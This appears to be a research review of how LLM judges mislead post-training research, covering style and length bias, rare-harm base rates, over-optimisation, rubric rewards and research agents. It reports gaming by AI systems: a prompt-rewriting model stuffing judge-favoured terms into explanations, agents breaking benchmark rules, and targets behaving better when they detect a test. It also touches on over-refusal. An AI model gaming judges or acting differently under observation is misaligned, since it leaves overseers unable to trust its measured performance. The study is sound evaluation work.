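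Errors like these could make a training method look safer than it is. Suppose two variants both give harmful answers to 20% of requests, but one has learned to write in a narrative style. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would label 35% of the ordinary variant's answers as harmful and 24% of the narrative one's, so harm would appear to fall by almost a third because of the change in style alone.

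Rewriting a reply might slightly change its content, so in *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a short fixed text before or after each unchanged reply. They tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. They also gave most of the judges the same unmodified reply three times, to measure how often a verdict changes by chance.

Added text barely changed most judges' verdicts, but two judges had serious weaknesses. One text made GPT-4o-mini change 58 of its 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" (19.9%), while judging the same input again changed 0.5% of its verdicts. The same text changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Another text changed 12.3% of the correct verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta built for content moderation. No added text changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is below the rate at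 which its verdicts change by chance.

The most effective texts also made a claim about the reply, so a critic could argue that they changed its meaning. Texts that added only tone, such as a disclaimer, changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Those rates are probably closer to what a change in a variant's tone would cause. Some additions had the opposite effect, such as a disclaimer that made Claude Haiku 4.5 flag ten harmful replies it had previously missed.

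Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o-mini's error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, while changing the judging prompt lowered it to 1.7%. The new prompt told the judge to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether specific, actionable harmful content was present. The original prompt had also told the judge to look at content rather than tone, so that instruction alone was not enough.

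Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts and found that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. Zhou and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-priced judges, on replies from models two generations old, so the rates may not hold for the strongest judges of 2026.

In post-training research, too, a judge's scores can depend on how its prompt is worded. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, paraphrased its judge's prompt, intending to keep the same criteria. The harm scores that the two versions gave the models' full outputs had a correlation of only 0.67, so one set explains less than half of the variance in the other.

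A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026). It agreed with the majority of human raters on 344 of 375 replies (91.7%, kappa 0.82). It flagged 12 of 135 safe replies (8.9%) and missed 19 of 240 unsafe ones (7.9%). These error rates are low enough for that data set, where 64% of the replies were unsafe, but a judge with the same rates would be much less useful for evaluating a well-trained assistant that rarely gives a harmful answer.

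### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. A researcher tests two model variants on 10,000 requests each. The old variant gives harmful answers to 2% of the requests, and the new one to 1%.

| | Old variant | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 294 | 297 |
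| All flagged answers | 474 | 387 |
| Reported rate of harm | 4.7% | 3.9% |

The new training halved the true rate of harmful answers, but the rate reported by the judge fell by less than a fifth. The reported rate is 3% plus 0.87 times the true rate, so a model that gave no harmful answers would still score 3%. Most of the flagged answers are harmless, 62% for the old variant and 77% for the new one.

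The small difference is also harder to detect. A perfect judge would need about 1,200 requests per variant for the gap to reach two standard errors, while this judge needs about 4,400. More requests don't help if the rate of false flags differs between variants. If the new variant's style raises that rate from 3% to 4%, its measured rate becomes 4.9%, and it looks slightly worse than the old variant even though it is safer.

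Raw agreement hides the problem when one verdict is much more common than the other. This judge is right on 96.9% of the new variant's answers, but its kappa is only 0.36. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* gives a real case in which two safety criteria had high raw agreement but a lower kappa because harmful answers were extremely rare. For this reason, Google's guidance on judges recommends chance-corrected measures, according to Lagonsin's (2026) summary in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

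Correcting for known error rates would recover the true rates of 2% and 1%, but it needs a very precise estimate of the 3% of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. An estimate from 300 harmless answers has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the difference between the variants. Human time is better spent reading the answers that the judge flagged. Here people would read 861 answers instead of 20,000, and they would find 180 harmful answers from the old variant and 90 from the new one. This comparison is fair if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from both variants. Checking that requires people to read a sample of the unflagged answers too.

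Sampling several answers to each request raises the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that gives only harmless answers fails on 26% of requests when a researcher samples ten answers and counts any flag as a failure.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed about 6,600 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so more than three quarters of the flags were wrong. The percentages printed beside these counts are swapped, but the counts fit the rest of the paper better. The raters' broad standard of harm included attempts to help even if they would have failed in practice, so an unusually strict definition can't explain the false flags.

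Four other safety judges did only slightly better than guessing on a balanced set of these answers. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest cases, so the test measures how well the other judges could correct its mistakes, not how well they do on ordinary data. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so a panel would not have helped. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as a failure.

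### When helpfulness and safety scores disagree

If a user asks how to kill a frozen program, one model variant might refuse because it misunderstands the word "kill", while another answers. A helpfulness judge prefers the variant that answers, but a judge that checks only for harmful content passes both.

The conflict is sharper for harmful requests. MT-Bench's pairwise prompt did not list harm among its criteria, so a judge that follows it literally can prefer a detailed harmful answer to a polite refusal. Suppose a variant wins half its comparisons with the baseline, and new training makes it refuse the harmful requests that make up 5% of the prompts. If it loses all of those comparisons, its win rate falls from 50% to 47.5%, and the researcher may reject training that worked as intended.

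Combining the two scores into one number doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example below, each variant receives 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Correct responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| Variant B | 20% | 10% | 85% |

Variants A and B have the same overall score, but A suits a children's service better and B may suit a hospital's poison unit. Researchers should report both error rates and measure each on its own set of requests.

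Zhou and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of needless refusals, which found that safer models also tend to refuse more harmless requests. They point out that judges measured both safety and needless refusals, so part of the link could come from the judges. A judge that mistakes a cautious tone for a refusal would make a cautious model look safer on harmful requests and more evasive on harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted safety judges' preferences by up to 98%. A variant could therefore improve its safety score by learning to open with an apology.

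### Scoring whole conversations

Some behaviour appears only over several turns. A model may give in to a user's false claim after the third objection, or hide a mistake it made earlier. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for testing such cases. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, called the target, playing the user and simulating any tools the scenario needs. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it.

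The judge has 36 default scales, including deception of the user, self-preservation and a general scale for misaligned behaviour. It first extracts quotations from the transcript, then uses them to write a summary and assign scores. Anthropic found that this order greatly reduced invented details. The general scale was among the hardest to calibrate. Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, against the explicit wording of the rubric, because it contained something else worth reporting. Adding separate scales such as "disappointing behaviour" seemed to reduce this, though Anthropic describes the evidence as anecdotal.

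In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models from three companies each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per tested model. These scores are far from independent, because five judges scored each transcript and all the transcripts came from the same 111 scenarios. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

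Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, although comparisons between models are generally informative. Each average covers all the scenarios, including many that do not try to elicit the behaviour being scored. As with rare harmful answers, small errors on those scenarios can hide a real difference between models. An accurate judge can also give a misleading score if the target detects the test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic suspects that this slightly lowered some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behaviour.

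Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so the reliability of its judge matters beyond research. Anthropic says people read the transcripts the judge scores as most concerning. This catches false alarms but not bad behaviour that the judge scored as harmless. Anthropic also advises researchers to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have read themselves.

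Another check is to compare several judges. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 independently scored the same audits. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking (gaming the test instead of doing the task) and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the conversations very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but MiniMax M2.5's correlations with them were 0.60 to 0.73. The comparison cannot show which judges were right, because no person scored the conversations for it.

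Human checks of audit judges are often small. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), people checked three judges, each looking for one narrow behaviour, on ten audits per judge. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, and the people did not see the judges' verdicts. One judge agreed with them on 7 of 10 audits. The researchers attributed the disagreement to people misreading the rubric. That may be right, but a check is much less useful if researchers can explain away its failures. The researchers also warn that ten audits are enough only to reveal a badly miscalibrated judge. Even if the sample had been random, 7 matches out of 10 would be compatible with a true agreement rate between about 35% and 93%.

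## How judge errors change which methods look promising

A judge's errors matter most when they change which training method a researcher pursues. The best evidence that researchers can trust a judge with that decision comes from AlpacaFarm, a simulator that replaces human annotators with language models.

### Simulated and human feedback in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same training methods twice to see whether both runs would rank the methods in the same order. In one run, language models chose the better answer in each training pair and later graded the trained models. In the other, people did both.

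Every method started from LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and the annotators picked the better one. Most of the methods then trained a reward model on those picks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the assistant to give high-reward answers, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Best-of-1024 leaves the assistant unchanged, samples 1,024 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Expert iteration fine-tunes the assistant on answers chosen that way. Binary FeedME continues fine-tuning on the preferred answers without a reward model. Each model's score was its win rate against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

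The simulated annotators were 13 prompts run on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4. For the training pairs, Dubois and colleagues also reversed a random 25% of the verdicts to mimic human inconsistency. Without that noise, the panel agreed with the majority of three crowd workers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another crowd worker. A thousand comparisons cost about $300 with people, $12 with the panel that graded the models, and $6 with the panel that labelled the training pairs. Labelling all the training pairs cost $3,000 with people and about $60 with the panel.

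| Method (LLaMA-7B, 2023) | Win rate, simulated feedback and grading | Win rate, human feedback and grading |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94, or 0.98 including models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA-7B. Only one pair of the six methods in the table changed places. The model trained on 52,000 examples ranked above the one trained on 10,000 in simulation, but below it with human judges. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the swap.

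The size of the gains is less reliable than their order. PPO gained about ten points over the starting point both in simulation and with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation, roughly two standard errors, but only 1.4 points with people. A researcher using only the simulator would have concluded that expert iteration works, but its gain in the human votes was too small to distinguish from no change.

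The test also provides little evidence about methods that a simulator wrongly rejects. Quark and binary reward conditioning did badly in development, so Dubois and colleagues did not pay people to grade them. Binary FeedME is the only weak method in the table that people graded, and they also rated it poorly.

The simulated annotators and the crowd workers also both preferred longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised that to 570. Part of the agreement between the two rankings may therefore come from this shared preference.

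### A leaderboard that changed order

On 19 March 2024, a model from the company Snorkel had a win rate of 34.9% on AlpacaEval and Claude 3 Opus had 29.0%, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Snorkel had trained its model from Mistral-7B, a small open model, by direct preference optimisation using PairRM, a model that ranks answers. For each prompt, the system wrote 16 answers and PairRM chose one. After the correction for length, the Snorkel model's win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%.

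| Model (judge: GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) | Average length, characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual AI, KTO with PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Yi-34B with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
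| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

In the part of the leaderboard printed in Dubois and colleagues' 2024 paper on length control, the preference-tuned open models lost the most points but not the most places. Guanaco-13B lost half a point and fell twelve places, because many weak models have nearly equal scores.

A small laboratory that used the raw leaderboard to plan its next project in March 2024 would have concluded that preference tuning and picking from 16 samples could lift a 7-billion-parameter model above Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model. The corrected leaderboard puts the smaller model ten points behind Opus and level with a nine-month-old version of GPT-4, which it had led by 19 points on the raw leaderboard.

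Dubois and colleagues noted that developers of open models may treat AlpacaEval as a target, and they found the reordering consistent with those models having exploited its length bias. This could happen unintentionally, because a developer who keeps whichever variant scores best will tend to keep variants that give longer answers.

Another explanation is that preference tuning usually lengthens answers, even when developers don't use AlpacaEval. The correction could also have penalised the open models for extra text that was useful, and it has to extrapolate for models that almost always write more than the baseline. The corrected ranking correlates better with Chatbot Arena, which supports the new order overall but doesn't settle the position of any one model. Human votes between the Snorkel model and GPT-4, with both answers at their natural length, would have tested their relative order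 directly.

Selecting from many samples does not always produce long answers. Samba-CoE, another system on the leaderboard, also returned the best of 16 answers. Its answers averaged 1,578 characters, and it gained 4.5 points from the correction.

### How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained LLaMA-7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical forum answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with two answers by a language model, one written to be good and the other to be bad.

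One study sorted answers from before and after PPO by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the reward gain at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from answers getting longer, since longer answers receive higher rewards.

| Result (2023) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
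| Average length before and after PPO, tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held answers from both models. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, the share was 15%. Stack's figure may be higher because its starting answers were already close to the length limit.

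The last row comes from a control experiment. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The length formula's targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each model with its starting point on 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. The length formula matched the reward model on all three sets, within that error.

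This does not mean that the annotators simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward wrote only 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the penalty for diverging from the starting model gave 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with fuller descriptions.

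PPO therefore probably did improve the answers, but the learned reward model gave no detectable gain in win rate over using length as the reward. A researcher who compared PPO only with the starting model would credit the reward model and might spend a month collecting more preferences for it. One more training run, with length as the reward, would reveal the mistake.

The preference data favoured length only slightly, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models strengthened this tendency, and their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

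No remedy that Singhal and colleagues tried worked on all three datasets. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked very well on Stack. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and they beat ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the same remedy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

### Style without knowledge

A variant can also win by adopting a style, which is harder to measure than length. In the Vicuna experiment of 2023, GPT-4 gave almost equal scores to the models trained on the small and the full training set, although the one trained on the full set scored ten points higher on MMLU. GPT-4 also scored the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca 4.54 and the 13-billion-parameter version 4.53, though the larger one answered 48.1% of MMLU questions correctly and the smaller one 40.1%. Neither more data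 nor a larger model would have seemed worth the money to someone who looked only at GPT-4's scores.

People can make the same mistake. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers at first rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. Targeted tests with known answers then showed that imitation had closed little of the gap on tasks the training data did not cover well. The models had copied ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but much less of its accuracy. Replacing a model judge with crowd workers would not have prevented this error.

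The choice of test can also decide which method wins. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared twenty combinations of training data and objective for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate and MixEval-Hard. The questions in MixEval-Hard have known answers, so GPT-3.5 Turbo only checks whether the model's answer matches. The table shows four of the twenty combinations.

| Training data and objective (2024) | Change in length-controlled win rate, points | Best change on MixEval-Hard, points |
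|---|---|---|
| Pairs of the model's own answers, GPT-4 Turbo picks the better; APO-down | +7.63 | +3.65 |
| A stronger model's answers; supervised fine-tuning | +6.99 | +2.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's small revisions of the model's answers; APO-zero | +5.08 | +7.65 |
| Pairs of the model's own answers, GPT-4 Turbo picks the better; direct preference optimisation | +4.98 | +4.00 |

The paper introduces two versions of its objective. APO-zero makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected ones.

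On AlpacaEval, the judge's picks rank first and the revisions rank behind two other combinations, while on MixEval-Hard the revisions rank first by a wide margin. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues treat MixEval-Hard as their main evidence, partly because its answers are known and partly because AlpacaEval cost too much to run on every model. Their MixEval-Hard figures are the best of 18 checkpoints from each run, which inflates every method's score. On a second version of the questions, the revisions still led, but only by 5.95 points to 5.35. The two benchmarks test different abilities, so both rankings could be correct for the abilities they measure.

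### When one judge both trains and measures

Over-optimisation is harder to detect when the judge that supplied the training signal also grades the final model. The reward model imperfectly copies the judge, the judge imperfectly reflects what people want, and training exploits both kinds of error. The model's score falls when training exploits the reward model's errors in copying the judge, but not when it exploits the judge's own errors.

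In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues ran PPO for longer and longer, and let best-of-n choose from more and more samples. When humans judged the outputs, the win rate rose and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. A noisy panel of simulated annotators reproduced the fall. A single GPT-4 prompt did not, although it agreed with people more often than the panel did. It also rated best-of-1024 much higher than PPO, while people preferred PPO.

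The more accurate annotator was thus the worse guide to which methods work. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to its more consistent labels. Individual annotations differed from the majority of other draws at a rate of 0.10 for GPT-4, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy panel. Consistent labels train a better reward model, so optimisation can go further before output quality starts to fall.

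Although the noisy panel was the better simulator for choosing a method, GPT-4's consistent preferences were better training data. When people graded the models, PPO trained on GPT-4's preferences won 50% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, against 44% for the starting model and 43% for PPO trained on the noisy panel's preferences. PPO trained on human preferences won 55%.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an invented example small enough to calculate exactly. The model has five possible answers, and the judge overrates the two rarest.

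| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If the system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, the probability that it returns a given answer is Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Here F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer, and G is the chance that it scores lower. For answer c, F is 0.96 and G is 0.80. The formula gives these averages:

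| Answers drawn | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With one draw, the judge looks almost perfectly calibrated because answers d and e make up only 4% of the output. An agreement test on ordinary answers would include few of them. With 1,024 draws, the system returns answer e about 99% of the time, and the judge gives full marks to output that is worse than the model's output without selection.

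The decline can also come early. In Wahi's other case, the judge overrates answer a, the most common one, and gives it the highest score. Drawing only two answers then cuts the true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

Fresh prompts show whether a method has memorised the old ones, but the same judge makes the same errors on them. Wahi therefore distinguishes independent inputs from independent evaluators. A judge from another family is only partly independent, because judges can share preferences. The D'Oosterlinck experiment may be slightly affected by the preference leakage described earlier, since GPT-4 Turbo both picked the training answers for the AlpacaEval winner and judged AlpacaEval.

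Researchers can also over-optimise by hand. In *Rainbow PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than ten variants of direct preference optimisation, each introduced with a claim to beat the original. They split the variants into seven components and used AlpacaEval, among other evidence, to decide which to keep. For example, they dropped one variant's loss function because it scored lower on AlpacaEval, although its theory makes weaker assumptions about people's preferences.

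Their combined method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66%. Taken literally, that result puts an 8-billion-parameter model level with GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured a 17-point gap between the same two models on MixEval-Hard before further training, and their own best method closed 45% of it. Neither paper reports the combined method's score on MixEval-Hard, so its true gain in knowledge is unknown. Some of the win-rate gain may come from the judge's errors, because the search over components and settings used the same win-rate benchmark.

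Researchers have even obtained high win rates on judge benchmarks with systems that give the same fixed answer to every prompt.

### Rubrics as rewards

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers gave researchers a reason to look for similar rewards elsewhere. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed one for open-ended questions in fields such as medicine. A judge scores each answer against weighted criteria for that prompt, much as in HealthBench, and the score is the reward.

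Scoring against a list of criteria makes some tricks harder, because a longer answer gains nothing unless the added text meets a criterion. But the list also gives training specific targets to exploit. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and a variant truly meets six of them, for a score of 60%. Training then teaches it to add a vague sentence on each of the other four topics, and the judge accepts 30% of those sentences as meeting the criteria. The expected score rises to 72%, although the answer contains no more useful information.

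Rubrics often missed the clinical errors in the altered medical answers described earlier. When a rubric score is the reward, training can make errors that the rubric doesn't cover more common if they appear alongside text that meets other criteria. Criteria that penalize mistakes help only with those their writers foresaw.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise that model's score. In one of them, an assistant reviewed legal documents, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The rewriting model found that the judge gave weight to certain standard terms, and it instructed the assistant to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate on explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the assistant's precision at finding defects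 did not change.

This example involved prompt rewriting, not reinforcement learning, and the evidence is a single author's account of test suites with between 9 and 100 cases. It is still a clear case because a second measure was recorded alongside the judge's pass rate. A researcher who recorded only the pass rate would have reported the largest gain of the project.

The same report describes a judge that looked more trustworthy than it was. Wahi's team tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its 1-to-5 quality scores exactly matched human scores in 80% of cases. On the full suite of 54 directories, the same prompt matched in 51.9% of cases. If the full suite includes the original 15, the judge matched human scores on only about 41% of the other 39.

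A sample of 15 is part of the reason. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Some of the apparent drop could also come from errors in the labels for the other 39 directories, which were supplied by a language model calibrated on the human scores. Still, the episode is a warning about any training result that relies on a custom judge. The judge's agreement with people should be measured on examples that played no part in writing its prompt.

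### Errors that cancel and errors that favour a method

Some judge errors are harmless in a comparison because they affect every variant equally. If a judge reverses its verdict at random with probability ε, a true win rate w becomes

judged win rate = ε + (1 − 2ε) × w.

If a judge flips 25% of its verdicts at random, the same noise rate as in AlpacaFarm's training labels, true win rates of 50% and 55% become 50% and 52.5%. The order stays the same, but the gap halves, so detecting it takes about four times as many prompts. Dubois and colleagues left this noise out of their grading because it does not change the ranking of models.

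A judge error that depends on the answers can bias the comparison between two variants. If the judge adds b_A points to variant A's win rate and b_B points to variant B's, the measured difference between them is the true difference plus b_A − b_B. The error cancels only when b_A and b_B are equal, and training methods produce answers that differ in the features that lead the judge to add points.

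| Judge error | When it cancels between variants | Methods that gain when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | On average, though gaps shrink | None |
| Position bias | When the order is random or the judge sees both orders | None |
| Strictness | When one judge grades every variant and scores stay away from the ends of the scale | None |
| Length bias | When variants write answers of similar length | PPO, preference optimisation and choosing the best of many samples |
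| Formatting bias | When variants use similar layouts | Fine-tuning on answers rich in markdown |
| Self-preference | When no variant learned from the judge's family, or all did equally | Fine-tuning on the judge's own answers |
| Missed factual errors | When variants are equally accurate | Imitation and small, polished datasets, over methods that add knowledge |
| Missing rubric criteria | When no variant trained on the rubric | Reinforcement learning with that rubric as the reward |

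Differences in answer length are the most common source of this problem, and they can arise even between runs of the same method. Singhal and colleagues trained WebGPT models with PPO at two strengths of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Answers averaged 230 tokens at the ordinary setting and 120 at three times the penalty. A judge comparing these runs would be given answers that differ almost twofold in length, although only one training setting changed.

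## Research agents that use judge scores as feedback

A research agent is a language model that runs the research loop itself, from reading the literature to choosing the next experiment. Some researchers expect agents to take over post-training research early because judges can score the results. Agents make the fastest progress where a computer can score every attempt cheaply, because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best. Judges can now cheaply score chat quality, helpfulness and safety, which used to require human raters, so research on those qualities should be among the first kinds that agents can do with little help.

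At AlpacaEval's 2023 prices, grading 150 variants would cost about $36,000 with crowd workers and $1,650 with GPT-4. The lower price justifies using GPT-4 only if its scores remain a good guide to quality after agents have spent days trying to raise them.

### Seven tasks, two of them judged

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model and ten hours on one GPU to improve its score on a benchmark. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. With four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, each agent faced 28 combinations.

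A program checks the answers on five of the seven benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini grades the other two. On ArenaHard-Writing, which consists of Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-5-mini compares each answer with one from Qwen3-1.7B. On HealthBench-Easy, it applies physicians' rubrics to 245 longer health conversations. Agents could run the scorer and get the judge's feedback throughout their work.

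Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in March 2026. The table gives its average over the four base models and three runs. The official models are the assistants that the developers made from the same base models. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base and official scores Opus 4.6 closed.

| Task (March 2026) | Graded by | Base models | Base models, examples in prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models | Gap closed |
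|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | Program | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | Program | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Program | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | GPT-5-mini | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Program | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
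| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Program | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) | GPT-5-mini | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly formed call to a software tool, fits the argument well. In some runs, agents even beat the official models. The writing result seems to contradict the argument, since the agent made little progress even though scores from a judge were easy to obtain.

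### Difficulty, compute or the judge

The table gives little evidence that grading by a judge makes tasks harder for agents. The five program-checked tasks range from 12% to 89% of the gap, and the two judged tasks are at 28% and 9%. An exact check did not help Opus 4.6 much on competition mathematics.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each task demands. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, which a short round of fine-tuning can fix. Function-calling scores depend on correct formatting. On writing, health and competition mathematics, base models given worked examples in the prompt did about as well as the models Opus 4.6 had spent ten hours training.

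The writing score also makes early progress look small because it measures wins against another model. The move from 1.3% to 7.8% is less than a tenth of the way to 70.2% in win rate. If the score behaves like an ordinary win rate, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the same move at a little over a third of the way in rating points. This is a rough estimate, since the scores are averages over four models.

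Official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours, but limited compute is a weaker explanation than this suggests, because many agents stopped well before their ten hours were up. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often finished in under ten hours.

Under the rules, agents could ask the judge, GPT-5-mini, for a score, but they could not use the interface to generate training data or rewards. On tasks with checkable answers, an agent could write its own reward function, and Claude agents sometimes followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning there. No agent did this on writing or health, where Rank and colleagues found a single attempt at preference optimisation. Some of the gap may therefore come from the ban on using the judge for training. A version of the benchmark that allowed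 judge-based rewards would test this.

Rank and colleagues also used an agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex to look for rule-breaking, and they gave flagged runs the base model's score. It flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval, so a program that checks answers exactly can still reward an agent that broke the rules.

### The scores of November 2026

Agents improved quickly on the judged tasks over the next eight months. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), researchers from Alibaba and several Chinese institutions compared their own system with general-purpose agents. Each system had ten hours on one GPU, and the scores in the table are averages over the four base models.

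| Agent | Writing | Health | Competition mathematics | Function calling | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 7.8 | 18.8 | 5.0 | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4 | 27.4 | 7.5 | 94.4 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 10.8 | 47.1 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.7 | 31.8 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 32.0 |
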